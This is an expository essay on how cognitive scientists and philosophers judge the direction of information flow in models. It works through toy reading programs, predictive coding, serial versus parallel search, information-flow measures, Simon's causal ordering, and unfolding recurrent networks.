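Program B fails the test under the natural mapping, which pairs its word unit, letter unit and answer with those of program A and leaves their values unchanged. It fails even without any intervention, because A's letter unit ends at 0.667 and B's at 0.4. Rescaling B's letter unit would not help, because its value of 0.4 would have to translate to 0.667 when the word unit is at 0.75 and to 0.4 when the word unit is at 0.5. In a constructive abstraction, the letter unit's translation can depend only on its own value.

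The test also clarifies the disagreement over Spratling's two wirings. If the modeller states the algorithm using only the input and the prediction units, both wirings implement it, because the mapping can leave out the error unit e₁. If the algorithm includes e₁ as a variable through which y₂ affects y₁, only the indirect wiring implements it.

### The objection from mimicry

Experimenters can set any variable in a computer program, but psychologists usually observe only what people are shown, what they answer and how long they take. If different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, a theory that places direction in the algorithm may be impossible to test on people.

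Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, made the best-known case for this worry. Some psychologists believed that people store mental images in a picture-like format, while others believed that they store abstract propositions, such as that a knight attacks a king. Anderson argued that neither side had refuted the other. To defend the picture theory, he described a deliberately crude version that stores a chess position as overlapping arrays of coloured dots with strings of words attached. Critics had objected that people can call up an image directly from a phrase like "my living room", without searching through stored pictures. Anderson's model can do this too, because the attached words serve as an index.

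Anderson argued that nobody can test a claim about a representation without also specifying the processes that operate on it. When two theories differ in how information is stored, a modeller can often adjust the processes to compensate. Suppose every state in one theory corresponds to exactly one state in the other. A process in the second theory can then convert a state into the first theory's format, perform the first theory's operation and convert the result back. Anderson concluded that behaviour alone could not establish whether an internal representation is pictorial or propositional, "barring decisive physiological data".

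Some mimicry of this kind leaves direction unchanged. Program A could store odds instead of probabilities. The word unit would hold 3 (three to one for WORK), the letter unit would start at 2/3, and the update would multiply them to get 2, a probability of 0.667. The format and arithmetic differ, but the word unit still changes the letter unit, and the causal abstraction test counts this as an implementation of program A. Mimicry is a problem for claims about direction only when the rival has a different pattern of influence, as program B does.

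Research on serial and parallel processing offers a closer comparison. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, which Buller describes, people saw a list of one to six digits, then a single digit, and had to say whether it had been on the list. Their response times rose in proportion to the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it. The usual interpretation is that people compare the digit with each item in turn and continue to the end even after they find a match.

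A parallel search can produce the same times as a serial one. Suppose one comparison takes 40 milliseconds at full capacity. A serial search through three digits takes 120 milliseconds. If all three comparisons run at once and each gets a third of the capacity, each takes 120 milliseconds, so the search takes just as long. Sternberg's result counts against a parallel search that takes the same time however long the list is, but not against one whose comparisons share a limited capacity.

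Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) write in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models* that serial and parallel models are "shockingly hard to tell apart". Researchers have often confused the question of serial or parallel order with three others: whether the search stops at a match, whether one comparison affects another, and how capacity changes with the number of items.

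### Timing, processing cost and internal measurement

Mimicry limits what some experiments can show, but there may still be a fact about which algorithm a person uses. For a realist, programs A and B remain different hypotheses even if no available experiment can distinguish them. Pylyshyn took the realist side, and in *Rules and Representations* (1988) he credited the linguist Noam Chomsky with bringing scientific realism back to psychology.

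The research on serial and parallel processing is no reason to give up on experiments either. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, argued that psychologists can and should distinguish the two. According to the paper's abstract, many studies claiming to settle the question used weak designs, and more promising methods exist. Thornton and Gilden, in *Parallel and Serial Processes in Visual Search*, also attribute decades of inconclusive results to traditional methods, and develop a stricter procedure.

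One way to improve on Sternberg's design is to slow down each comparison separately, for instance by blurring a digit. Suppose there are two comparisons of 40 milliseconds each, and blurring adds 20 milliseconds to a comparison. The table shows the total time in milliseconds if the search always completes both comparisons.

| Digits blurred | Serial | Parallel, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 40 |
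| One | 100 | 60 |
| Both | 120 | 60 |

The two delays add up in the serial search but overlap in the parallel search. A psychologist would still need separate evidence about capacity to interpret the result. If the comparisons share a fixed capacity, and the one that finishes first releases its share to the other, the total time depends only on the total amount of work. The parallel search would then take 80, 100 and 120 milliseconds, the same as the serial one.

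Pylyshyn regarded evidence about how much processing a task requires as the main way to choose between weakly equivalent theories, which specify the same input-output function. If people use an algorithm that needs more steps for some inputs, they should take longer on those inputs. No such prediction follows from a theory that specifies only a function. On the same machine, adding (2n − n) should take longer than adding n, unless the machine has a built-in instruction for computing 2n − n.

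Buller accepts this kind of evidence only if kinds of computational state correspond regularly to kinds of brain state. Otherwise the brain might carry out the same computational step by a different kind of process each time, and the number of steps would not predict how long the computation takes. He concludes that research on mental algorithms has to proceed together with research on the brain. The algorithmic view is therefore less independent of hardware than it first appears. Many devices may run the same algorithm, but one needs to know something about a device to find out which algorithm it runs.

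Anderson suggested that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice further, perhaps enough to show whether people have separate codes for visual and verbal information. Buller is more doubtful about simplicity as a guide. On the usual interpretation of Sternberg's experiment, people keep searching a list after finding the digit they are looking for, so the brain does not always use the most efficient procedure.

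Anderson's critics also questioned how far mimicry extends. *Distinguishing theories of representation* (Hayes-Roth, 1978) lists five fallacies in Anderson's argument, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. Programs A and B show why this assumption matters. Suppose both clear the word unit after they print an answer. Program B's letter unit still holds 0.4, the smudge's support for K, but program A's holds 0.667, which many combinations of context and smudge could have produced. If someone then asked how the smudge looked on its own, only program B could answer. The two programs are equivalent only for the original question, so someone could tell them apart by asking a new one, without access to their internal units.

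Recording the letter unit directly would be an even simpler way to tell the two programs apart. In the brain, researchers first have to find something that corresponds to that unit. Cooper and Peebles are cautious about how much brain imaging has contributed to such questions. One region may serve several functions, and one function may involve several regions, so activity in a region does not reliably reveal which process is taking place. They cite six case studies by Max Coltheart in which imaging failed to decide between psychological theories, although Coltheart did not claim that it never could. Artificial networks do not pose this difficulty, because researchers can record and set every unit, limited only by the computing power their methods require.

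### Which mappings to allow

Even complete access to a system leaves one question open. Program B failed to implement program A under the natural mapping, but there is another mapping under which it succeeds. Leave the word unit as it is, and define a new "letter value" by combining B's two units:

V = W·L₂ / (W·L₂ + (1 − W)(1 − L₂)).

As long as W is not 0 or 1, V and W together determine L₂, so this description loses no information. In program B, V depends on the word unit and the smudge in the same way that A's final letter value does, and the answer equals V. Program B described in these variables therefore has the same causal model as program A, including an influence of the word level on the "letter level".

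This mapping requires an unusual intervention. To set V to 0.9, an experimenter must set B's letter unit to 0.9 if the word unit is at 0.5, to 0.75 if the word unit is at 0.75, and to 0.5 if the word unit is at 0.9. To keep V at 0.9 while the word unit varies, the experimenter has to make the letter unit depend on the word unit, a connection that program B does not have.

Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a *translation*. It replaces a system's variables with new ones so that each combination of old values corresponds to exactly one combination of new values. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm's causal model is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. The account is incomplete until someone specifies which translations are allowed.

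Forbidding all translations would exclude too much, because trained networks often spread several quantities across the same units. Suppose two units hold the sum and the difference of a word value and a letter value, so that 0.75 and 0.4 appear as 1.15 and 0.35. Neither unit corresponds to the word or the letter, but half their sum is the word value and half their difference is the letter value. Geiger and colleagues report a real case in a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers could not find groups of units that corresponded to the two within-pair comparisons, but they found both comparisons after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activity.

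If any translation between variables were allowed, almost any network that performs a task would implement any algorithm for it, according to a theorem that Geiger and colleagues discuss. Many researchers therefore allow only linear translations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of old ones. This restriction would not reliably exclude the strange mapping from program B to program A. If B's units stored the logarithms of odds, combining the context with the smudge would mean adding the two units' values, and the new letter value would be W + L₂, which is linear.

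Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of mapping to representation because explanations in cognitive science usually include claims about what internal states stand for. If a psychologist says that a child solves the matching task by comparing each pair, this implies that some state in the child represents the sameness of, for example, two facial expressions. They use three conditions for such a claim: the state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information in the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The first two depend on the state's causal role, which a mapping assigns. A looser rule about mappings therefore produces more claims about both representation and implementation.

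The condition about error creates a further difficulty. A network might follow the matching algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as identical. It is natural to say that the network misrepresents that pair, but an algorithm with this exception built in would fit the network perfectly and leave no error to explain. Anyone who calls the response a mistake must prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it predicts the network less accurately.

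Some philosophers would solve the problem by requiring an independent account of representation and allowing only mappings that respect it. Geiger and colleagues do not require this for implementation. If a mapping lets an experimenter control the system in the way the algorithm predicts, they count the system as implementing the algorithm. They then ask whether the mapping also helps to predict what the system will do in new cases. A child who really compares each pair should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, if she can tell up from down. A contrived mapping that fits only the original task gives no reason to expect this.

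Program B's strange mapping does badly by this standard. If V were the content of B's letter level, we would expect B to report 0.667 when a new task reads out the letter unit, but it would report 0.4. This is a reason to reject the claim that context influences B's letter level, though how well the mapping predicts new behaviour is a separate question from whether it passes the test of implementation. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between sets of tasks.

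## The view that informational direction is a matter of labelling

On the third view of direction, descriptions of what a system's signals mean are labels that researchers choose. Two researchers can agree on every unit and connection in a system, yet one may describe a signal travelling up the hierarchy as an error in a prediction and the other as a report of the stimulus. The philosopher Rosa Cao argued for a version of this view in 2020, in a critique of predictive processing, the family of theories on which the brain perceives by predicting its own sensory input. This family includes predictive coding, whose equations Spratling rearranged.

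### Cao's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. What is new in predictive processing, as an account of perception, is the content it assigns to signals. Signals that travel down are predictions and signals that travel up are errors.
2. Nothing in the theory determines which content a neural signal has.
3. Apart from these contents, the theory adds little to older accounts. It has much the same causal structure, and its signals carry much the same statistical information.

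Cao concludes that anyone can restate the theory in traditional terms, with information about the stimulus going up and the influence of context coming down. No present or future data would favour one version over the other.

The first premise is a literal reading of what the theory's advocates say. According to the philosopher Andy Clark, one of the best known of them, the theory breaks with tradition by claiming that the forward flow conveys only errors and the backward flow only predictions.

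A comparison with engineering clarifies the second premise. Engineers first used linear predictive coding to compress audio and video. They could transmit differences from a prediction instead of the values themselves because they had set a convention for decoding the differences. Nobody has set such a convention for neurons. Without one, Cao argues, only a signal's effect on its receiver can determine the signal's content, and this effect is the same under both descriptions.

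Suppose a later stage sends the value 0.75 down to a letter stage whose activity is 0.4, and the difference, −0.35, travels back up. A predictive theorist would say that the prediction was too high by 0.35. A traditional theorist would say that the signal gives the letter stage's activity of 0.4, on a scale whose zero point is 0.75. The later stage has the 0.75, so it can add it to −0.35 and recover 0.4. For a receiver that has the prediction, the error and the original activity carry the same information about the stimulus.

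Cao states limits to the third premise. The traditional account she has in mind includes feedback, and she counts a purely feedforward model as a different theory. She considers only perception, not action, and only over short periods after learning has set the weights. She also leaves open the hypothesis that spikes from higher areas physically cancel incoming ones, much as noise-cancelling headphones cancel sound. Researchers could test that hypothesis if they identified the right cells.

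Her argument therefore does not affect claims about causal structure. It is still a question for experiment whether the cortex has Spratling's direct or indirect wiring, and programs A and B still differ, because relabelling cannot turn one into the other.

### Whether labels can guide research

A defender of predictive processing could reply that labels are useful because they suggest what to look for. Someone who thinks that upward signals are errors will look for neurons that respond more strongly to surprising stimuli. Cao accepts that the framework may help research in this way.

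The reply works well for the brain's response to reward. In a standard model of learning, the reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The label "error" therefore comes with a testable formula, which accurately predicts how dopamine neurons in one region of the midbrain fire when a reward is expected, unexpected or smaller than expected.

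In perception the label is harder to test. Many neurons respond less when a stimulus continues or repeats. A predictive theorist can attribute this to expectation, but the neurons may instead be fatigued, and both expectation and fatigue increase the longer a stimulus lasts. Experimenters have tried to separate the two with a cue that signals what comes next, but a cue works only through past experience with it, which introduces another possible explanation. Even a clear effect of surprise would show only under what conditions the neurons fire, and a traditional theorist could accept it as an effect of context.

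Defenders also claim that sending errors is efficient because errors are smaller than the original values. This claim is testable too, but it isn't always true. If the brightness of a pixel runs from 0 to 100, its prediction error can run from −100 to 100, which is a wider range. The saving depends on how accurate the predictions usually are. Evidence that the signals are smaller would be consistent with both descriptions.

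The framework's flexibility further weakens the reply. *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing* discusses quick strategies for action that seem to be the opposite of relying on a rich internal model, and argues that they also fit the framework, as frugal predictions for controlling action. Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, regard this kind of breadth as a weakness. They call predictive processing "a universal modeling tool with an unrestricted number of degrees of freedom", and think it should inform theories rather than serve as a unifying theory. A label that fits almost any result gives little guidance. It helps when it comes with a quantitative model of particular cells, as it does for dopamine, but then the data support the model and not the label alone.

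In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) reply more directly to the claim that nothing fixes the contents. They draw on teleosemantics, the theory that a signal's content depends on its function, and in particular on Ruth Millikan's model of senders and receivers. On their account, a prediction represents a state of the world, and a prediction error represents the discrepancy between the prediction and that state.

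In the example above, the later stage lowers its estimate when it receives −0.35. One can say that this response succeeds because the estimate of 0.75 was too high, but a traditional theorist can say that it succeeds because the letter stage's activity was 0.4. Given that the later stage sent 0.75, these conditions are equivalent. Pain and Mann give a principled reason to use the predictive labels, but it is not clear that their account rules out the traditional ones. They are also pluralists about content, and do not expect one notion of representation to suit every explanation in cognitive science.

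### Current information and built-in information

Many claims about top-down effects are about whether stored knowledge affects perception, not about what a signal means, and psychology textbooks often define top-down processing this way. In *Distinguishing Top-Down From Bottom-Up Effects*, Shea objects that this definition is too broad. A visual process that finds the edges of objects from changes in contrast relies on stored information that such changes usually mark edges, but psychologists rightly do not call this a top-down effect.

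Shea's solution is to distinguish two ways in which a system can hold information:

- Information is *implicit* if it exists only in a process's disposition to move from one representation to another. It can affect later processing only through the representations that it connects.
- A representation is *explicit* if it is currently active and could serve as input to many other processes.

A top-down influence is an effect of an explicit representation on a process, provided that the system does not compute the representation more directly than the current input affects the process. Every other influence is bottom-up. A top-down effect must also run through representations inside the system, so a belief that changes what someone sees by making them move their eyes is not an example of top-down processing.

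To apply this to reading, suppose that the probabilities of 0.75 for WORK and 0.25 for WORD reflect how often each word occurs. A network receives the marks at all four letter positions at once, and its output unit gives the support for K in the last position. Training has given it weights that multiply the odds of K against D by 3 when the first three letters are WOR. It has no word units and no feedback connections. For the usual smudge, the network gives K a probability of 0.667.

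The network gives the same answer as program A. Its processing is top-down on the textbook definition, because it uses knowledge about words to interpret a letter. On Shea's definition it is bottom-up, because the word frequencies exist only in the weights. Another process could not take the weights as input to determine which word is more common. In program A, the word unit holds 0.75 as an active value that any other process could use.

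This difference affects behaviour. Suppose the rest of the sentence now makes WORD three times as likely as WORK. Program A's word unit changes to 0.25, and its answer falls to 0.182. The trained network would keep answering 0.667 until further training changed its weights.

Teufel and Fletcher (2020), in *Forms of prediction in the nervous system*, make a similar distinction for the brain. They call prior information about regularities "constraints" if the regularities hold in every context, and "expectations" if they depend on context. Vertical and horizontal edges are especially common in natural scenes, and the primary visual cortex seems to have more neurons tuned to these orientations than to others, and to tune them more narrowly. This arrangement could bias perception towards the common orientations without any signal from a higher area. In another example, groups of neurons that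 respond to words in English speakers tend to cover a region of the visual field that is wider than it is tall.

Teufel and Fletcher hypothesise that the brain handles context-dependent regularities through top-down processing. The brain may do so, but dependence on context alone does not establish feedback to earlier stages. Program B, for example, uses the context afresh on every run and never sends it to the letter unit.

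Both distinctions also depend on where one process ends and another begins. Teufel and Fletcher count sideways connections within the primary visual cortex as bottom-up processing, though a modeller who divided that area into several stages might not. On Shea's definition, the context has a top-down influence on program B's decision unit but not on its letter unit. If a modeller treats the two units as one process, the context has a top-down influence on that process.

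### Flow about a message

One can measure whether information reaches a particular unit once it is clear what the information is about. Transfer entropy does not specify this, and neither does *Granger causality*, an older measure of prediction over time that Lizier and Prokopenko describe as transfer entropy's linear counterpart.

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, define flow about a particular *message*. Their systems consist of nodes that send values to one another along one-way connections, called edges, at successive time steps. They treat whatever a node remembers as a value that it sends to itself. The experimenter chooses the message M, a random quantity that enters the system at the start, such as which of two pictures an animal sees. Information about M flows on an edge E if

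I(M; X_E | X_S) > 0

for at least one set S of other edges at the same time step. X_E is the value on the edge, and X_S stands for the values on the edges in S. The left side is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much X_E adds to what X_S already reveals about M. The set S can be empty, in which case the formula is ordinary mutual information.

Other edges are included because two wires can carry a message jointly when neither carries it alone. Let the message M be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let K be a random key that is also 0 or 1. One wire carries K, and the other carries M XOR K, which is 1 if M and K differ and 0 otherwise.

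| M | K | M XOR K |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Whether the first wire carries 0 or 1, M is as likely to be 0 as 1. The key alone also reveals nothing about M. But anyone who reads both wires can recover M exactly, so together they carry one bit of information about M. If a researcher tested each wire separately, the message would seem to vanish and then reappear at the node that combines them.

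The definition allows every possible set of other edges, because testing each wire together with all the others would not solve the problem. If both wires in the example had duplicates, no wire would add anything to the other three. Applying the definition takes a lot of computation, since just 20 other edges give more than a million sets to test.

In return, Venkatesh and colleagues can prove that the message never disappears in this way. If a node's output depends on M, an unbroken path of edges that carry information about M must lead from the input to that node. Suppose there were no such path. One could then divide the nodes into two groups, with the input nodes in the first and that node in the second, so that no edge from the first group to the second carried information about M. The earliest nodes in the second group would receive no information about M, and any random values they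 generated would be independent of M, so their outputs would be too. The same reasoning would apply at each later step up to the original node, so its output could not depend on M, which contradicts the assumption.

The guarantee assumes that the researcher observes every edge, because a hidden node could carry the missing part of a path. The definition also implies that information about M flows on the key's wire, even though the node that generated the key received nothing about M. Venkatesh and colleagues call such a node an *orphan*. They point out that no measure based only on observation could avoid this while still detecting flow on the other wire. M XOR K and K are statistically interchangeable, since each is random on its own and the two together determine M. An intervention does distinguish them, because flipping M and leaving K alone changes the wire that carries M XOR K but not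 the key's wire.

### Prediction and intervention

Lizier and Prokopenko use Ay and Polani's interventional measure, which relies on this difference. It replaces the probability of the destination's state given an *observed* source with its probability after someone *sets* the source. *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022) calls this step *interventional conditioning*.

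The measures can diverge widely when two units copy each other. At every step, X takes Y's last value and Y takes X's last value. If X starts at 1 and Y at 0, X alternates between 1 and 0. X's last two values predict its next value perfectly, so knowing Y adds nothing and the transfer entropy from Y to X is zero. But X only copies Y, so if an experimenter sets Y to 0 or 1 at random, X follows it every time and the interventional measure is one bit. The repeating regions of Lizier and Prokopenko's cellular automaton work similarly, since their cells store part of their own pattern in their neighbours and later retrieve it.

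Transfer entropy can also overstate a source's influence. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that it attributes influence to single sources when that influence has no single location. For example, suppose a unit's next state is the XOR of its own last state and the state of a source, both random. The transfer entropy from the source is one bit, even though the source's state alone gives no information about the unit's next state.

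Feedback creates a problem for Granger causality. Venkatesh and colleagues illustrate this with a communication scheme due to Schalkwijk and Kailath. Alice wants to send Bob a number over a noisy line, and Bob can reply over a noiseless one. Suppose the number is 10 and the noise adds 2. Bob receives 12 and sends this back as his estimate. Alice then sends only the difference between her number and his estimate, −2. If the noise this time is −1, Bob receives −3. He adds half of this to his estimate, which becomes 10.5. In later rounds he adds a third of what he receives, then a quarter, and his estimate approaches 10.

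The number passes from Alice to Bob. But Bob's estimates perfectly predict what Alice will send next, while noise prevents Alice's signals from perfectly predicting Bob's estimates. The Granger measure is therefore infinite from Bob to Alice and finite from Alice to Bob. A researcher who took the larger value as the direction of the message would wrongly conclude that it passes from Bob to Alice.

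Like predictive coding, this scheme sends errors forward and estimates back, so it also helps to clarify Cao's argument. After the first round, Alice's signals depend only on the accumulated noise, not on the number she wants to send. But each signal, combined with Bob's estimate, gives the number exactly. For example, a signal of −2 and an estimate of 12 give 10. The forward signals are therefore errors and also carry information about the message.

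Sending errors is still physically different from sending 10 in every round. Someone who recorded only the forward line over many messages could tell the two codes apart, because only the repeated number would be informative on its own. Cao's relabelling changes only how the signals are described, so it does not make every code for the same message equivalent.

### The measure applied to programs A and B

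In programs A and B, the message can be the word context. Suppose an experimenter keeps the smudge's support for K at 0.4 and tosses a coin to set the context's support for WORK to 0.75 or 0.25. The table shows how much information each value carries about the context.

| Value | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Word unit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Letter unit at first | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Letter unit afterwards | 1 bit | 0 bits |
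| Answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In program A, the letter unit ends at 0.667 or 0.182, depending on the context. In program B, it stays at 0.4, and a value that never changes cannot carry information about anything, even in combination with other values. Both programs have a path from the context to the answer. In program A, the path passes through the letter unit, but in program B, it goes straight from the word unit to the decision unit.

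The result depends on how the experimenter chooses the inputs. If the contexts and smudges both depend on the printed word, as in the earlier example, program B's letter unit carries a little information about the context. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend designing experiments so that the quantities of interest vary independently, which would remove this correlation.

Even independent inputs can produce an orphan. Suppose a second coin sets the smudge's support for K to 0.75 or 0.25. In half the runs, the context and the smudge favour different letters equally strongly, and program B answers 0.5. Someone who knows the answer was 0.5 can work out the context from the letter unit, because a letter value of 0.25 then implies a context of 0.75. Under the definition, B's letter unit therefore carries half a bit about the context once the answer exists, though nothing has passed to it from the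 word unit. Changing the context and checking whether the letter unit changes would avoid this mistake.

None of these measures would detect the word frequencies built into the trained letter network, because they stay the same from run to run and so cannot serve as a message. To find out what the frequencies contribute, a researcher would have to change the weights or compare networks trained on different text.

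The choice of message also affects which paths appear. Venkatesh and colleagues analyse a small network that computes the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. When the message determined whether the input was 0, 0, 0, 0 or 1, 0, 1, 0, information about the message flowed through only part of the network. A different pair of signals produced different paths in the same network.

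A claim that information flows from one stage to another is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the message, the range of inputs and the boundaries of the stages. The researcher chooses these, but whether a unit then carries information about the message, and whether other processes can use a piece of stored information, are facts about the particular implementation. Cao's argument leaves only the choice between "error" and "report of the stimulus" as a matter of labelling, where both describe the same value on the same connection, with the same effect on its receiver.

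## Which kinds of equivalence preserve causal claims

Modellers often call two systems "the same model" because they match in some respect, and then carry a causal claim over from one to the other. Whether the claim stays true depends on what matched. There are four common standards, from the loosest to the strictest:

- Same solutions: the systems' equations have the same numbers as their solution.
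- Same outputs: the systems give the same output for every input.
- Same internal trajectories: they also pass through corresponding internal states or events in the same order.
- Same responses to intervention: they also respond alike when someone sets corresponding internal variables.

### Same solutions

The equations x = 3 and y = 2x have only one solution, x = 3 and y = 6. The equations x + y = 9 and y = 2x have the same solution, but the steps to reach it are different.

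In 1953 the economist Herbert Simon proposed a way to find a causal order in a system of equations, which he called *causal ordering*. The method starts with the smallest group of equations that can be solved without the others, meaning one with as many equations as unknowns. The variables in that group come first. It then substitutes their values into the remaining equations and repeats the search. In the system x = 3, y = 2x, the first equation can be solved alone, so x comes before y. In the system x + y = 9, y = 2x, neither equation can be solved alone, so neither variable comes first.

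The difference matters when someone asks what would happen if x were 5. In the ordered system, the rule for x is x = 3, so an intervention replaces that rule with x = 5, which gives y = 10. In the unordered system, no equation is the rule for x, so the system doesn't specify which equation to replace. With x set to 5, dropping x + y = 9 gives y = 10, dropping y = 2x gives y = 4, and keeping both leaves no solution.

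Two more systems with the same solution show how little the solution settles.

| System | Causal order | y after setting x to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3, y = 2x | x before y | 10 |
| x = 3, x + y = 9 | x before y | 4 |
| y = 6, y = 2x | y before x | 6 |
| x + y = 9, y = 2x | none | 10 or 4, depending on the equation dropped |

The top two rows have the same causal order but different answers. Simon's method uses only which variables appear in which equations, and this is the same in both rows. The order therefore shows that x affects y, but calculating by how much requires the equations themselves.

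In a passage from *Models of Man* (1957) reproduced on AZ Quotes, Simon wrote that his causal concepts apply to a model, meaning a system of equations, and not to the world the model is supposed to describe. This leaves open what justifies choosing one way of writing the equations over the others, since algebra allows all four.

That question became pressing when researchers in artificial intelligence wanted programs to explain how physical devices work. Yumi Iwasaki and Simon applied causal ordering to devices in a paper of July 1986. dblp's *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 29* lists a response by Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown in the same issue, followed by a reply from Iwasaki and Simon. Simon's method takes the causal order from the equations, whereas de Kleer and Brown's takes it from the layout of the device, by tracing a disturbance from component to component along the connections.

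The two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. If each equation describes one mechanism in the device, such as a valve or a spring, then writing the equations already requires knowledge of the device. Someone who rearranges them freely, as algebra permits, loses that knowledge and has no reason to trust the order.

Even when each equation describes a real mechanism, the order can be wrong if the equations describe only the state in which a system comes to rest. A bathtub with the tap running and the plug out is an example. Suppose water enters at 6 litres a minute and leaves at a rate, in litres a minute, of 0.3 times its depth in centimetres. The depth settles at 20 centimetres, where three equations hold:

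- inflow = 6
- outflow = inflow
- outflow = 0.3 × depth

Causal ordering puts inflow first, then outflow, then depth. But people would rightly say that depth drives outflow, because deeper water pushes harder on the drain. If someone pours in a bucket of water and raises the depth to 30 centimetres, the outflow rises to 9 litres a minute and then falls back as the tub drains. According to the three equations, a change in depth would leave the outflow at 6 litres a minute.

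The remedy is to replace "outflow = inflow" with an equation for change, in which the depth changes in proportion to inflow minus outflow. The depth at any moment then determines the outflow, and the outflow affects how the depth changes next. The resting state is still 20 centimetres, but the causal order of depth and outflow is reversed. *Causal Ordering in a Mixed Structure* (Iwasaki, 1988) extended Simon's method to systems that mix equations for change with equations for equilibrium. The resulting order is closer to people's intuitions when those intuitions already involve such a mixture.

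Relaxation and a forward pass in a predictive coding network likewise end at the same values but differ in their direction of influence.

### Same outputs

Two systems can reach the same solution in one case by coincidence. Giving the same output for every input is a much stronger condition, but a recurrent network and a network without loops can match even in this way.

The standard method for producing such a pair is unfolding, also called unrolling:

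1. Choose how many steps the recurrent network will run.
2. Make one copy of every unit for the starting state and one for each step.
3. Replace each connection from a unit p to a unit q with connections from p's copy at each step to q's copy at the next step, keeping the same weight.
4. Feed the input for each step into the copies for the following step.

Every connection in the new network now runs from an earlier copy to a later one, so there are no loops.

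Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, use a network with two units, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The network outputs the value of x. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y becomes 1 if x's previous value differs from the current input and 0 otherwise. Suppose both units start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 1 and 0.

| Step | x (output) | y | Input |
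|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | |

The recurrent network uses two units, and each affects the other. The unfolded network has eight, one for every value in the x and y columns, and gives the same outputs: 0, 0, 1, 1. The recurrent network can keep running after that, but the unfolded network stops because it has nowhere to receive a fourth input.

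Unfolding also turns program A from the reading example into something very like program B. Program A's letter unit holds 0.4 and later 0.667, so the unfolded program has a separate letter unit for each value. One stays at 0.4, and the other combines that 0.4 with the word unit's 0.75 to get 0.667. Program B has the same arrangement, except that its programmer called the last unit a decision unit. The unfolded program has flow from the word level to the letter level if the letter level includes both copies of the letter unit, but not if it includes only the copy that receives the smudge.

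Vision scientists have argued about whether unfolding makes recurrence unimportant. The brain has recurrent connections and many artificial networks for recognising images do not, so some researchers have suggested that certain difficult tasks require recurrence. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) call this a myth. Any recurrent network that runs for a finite time can be unfolded into an equivalent feedforward network of finite depth, so in principle no finite task requires recurrence. Engineers rely on this equivalence when they train recurrent networks, since the usual software unfolds the network first.

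This argument refutes the claim that recurrence is necessary, but it does not show that recurrence makes no difference. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish what a network computes from how it is implemented, and they note that a recurrent implementation needs less computer memory, fewer neurons and less energy, and allows more flexible processing. Unfolding a recurrent network can make it much larger. For example, a network of 1,000 units that runs for 50 steps has 51,000 units once unfolded. The existence of a feedforward equivalent also gives no reason to think that the brain uses it.

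Wichmann and Geirhos also write that a feedforward network can implement any algorithm that a recurrent one can. This is true of an unfolded network, which has a unit for every intermediate value, but not of a lookup table, which produces the right outputs without computing intermediate values.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks whose outputs match, though neither is an unfolded version of the other. The recurrent network has four units, each of which reads the other three. Each unit should switch on if an odd number of its inputs are on, but it makes random errors. The four units are correct with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The feedforward network is a chain. Its first unit switches on or off at random, and each later unit correctly copies the one before it with a probability of about 0.697.

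The experimenter sets the first unit of either network and reads the output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the output is the first unit again, and in the chain, it is the third unit.

Of the four starting values, only unit 1's affects the recurrent network's output. After one step, units 2, 3 and 4 each indicate whether the sum of the other three units' starting values is odd or even. Unit 1 then combines these three results. Its own starting value contributes to all three, while each other unit's contributes to only two. Counting a value twice doesn't change whether a total is odd or even, so the other three starting values cancel. Allowing for errors, the output equals the input with probability 0.578.

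In the chain, the output equals the input if both copying steps succeed or both fail. The probability of this is 0.697² + 0.303², which is also 0.578. At this delay, the two networks produce each output with exactly the same probability from every starting state.

They differ in *integrated information*, which measures how much less a system would constrain its own past and next states if it were cut into parts in the least damaging way. It is zero if some part can be disconnected without loss, as the chain's first unit can, because it receives no inputs. He and colleagues calculate 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and 0 for the chain.

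They also prove a general limit on what an experiment can establish. For any claim about a network's mechanism, they define an information distance, D*, as the information per trial that separates the network from the nearest one for which the claim is false, under the best choice of allowed experiments. If D* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim with a controlled risk of error. If D* is positive, a test that wrongly asserts the claim with probability at most α, and is sure to assert it for this network, needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. D* is zero for the claim that the recurrent network has any integrated information when the experimenter can only set the input and read the output at the two-step delay.

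The two networks are easier to tell apart when an experimenter can record interior units. If the recurrent network is the true system, and the experimenter can set the starting states and record one interior unit, the odds in its favour reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Recording all four units cuts this to about four trials. An experimenter could also distinguish the networks without interior recordings by changing the delay, because after one step or three, their corresponding units respond with different probabilities.

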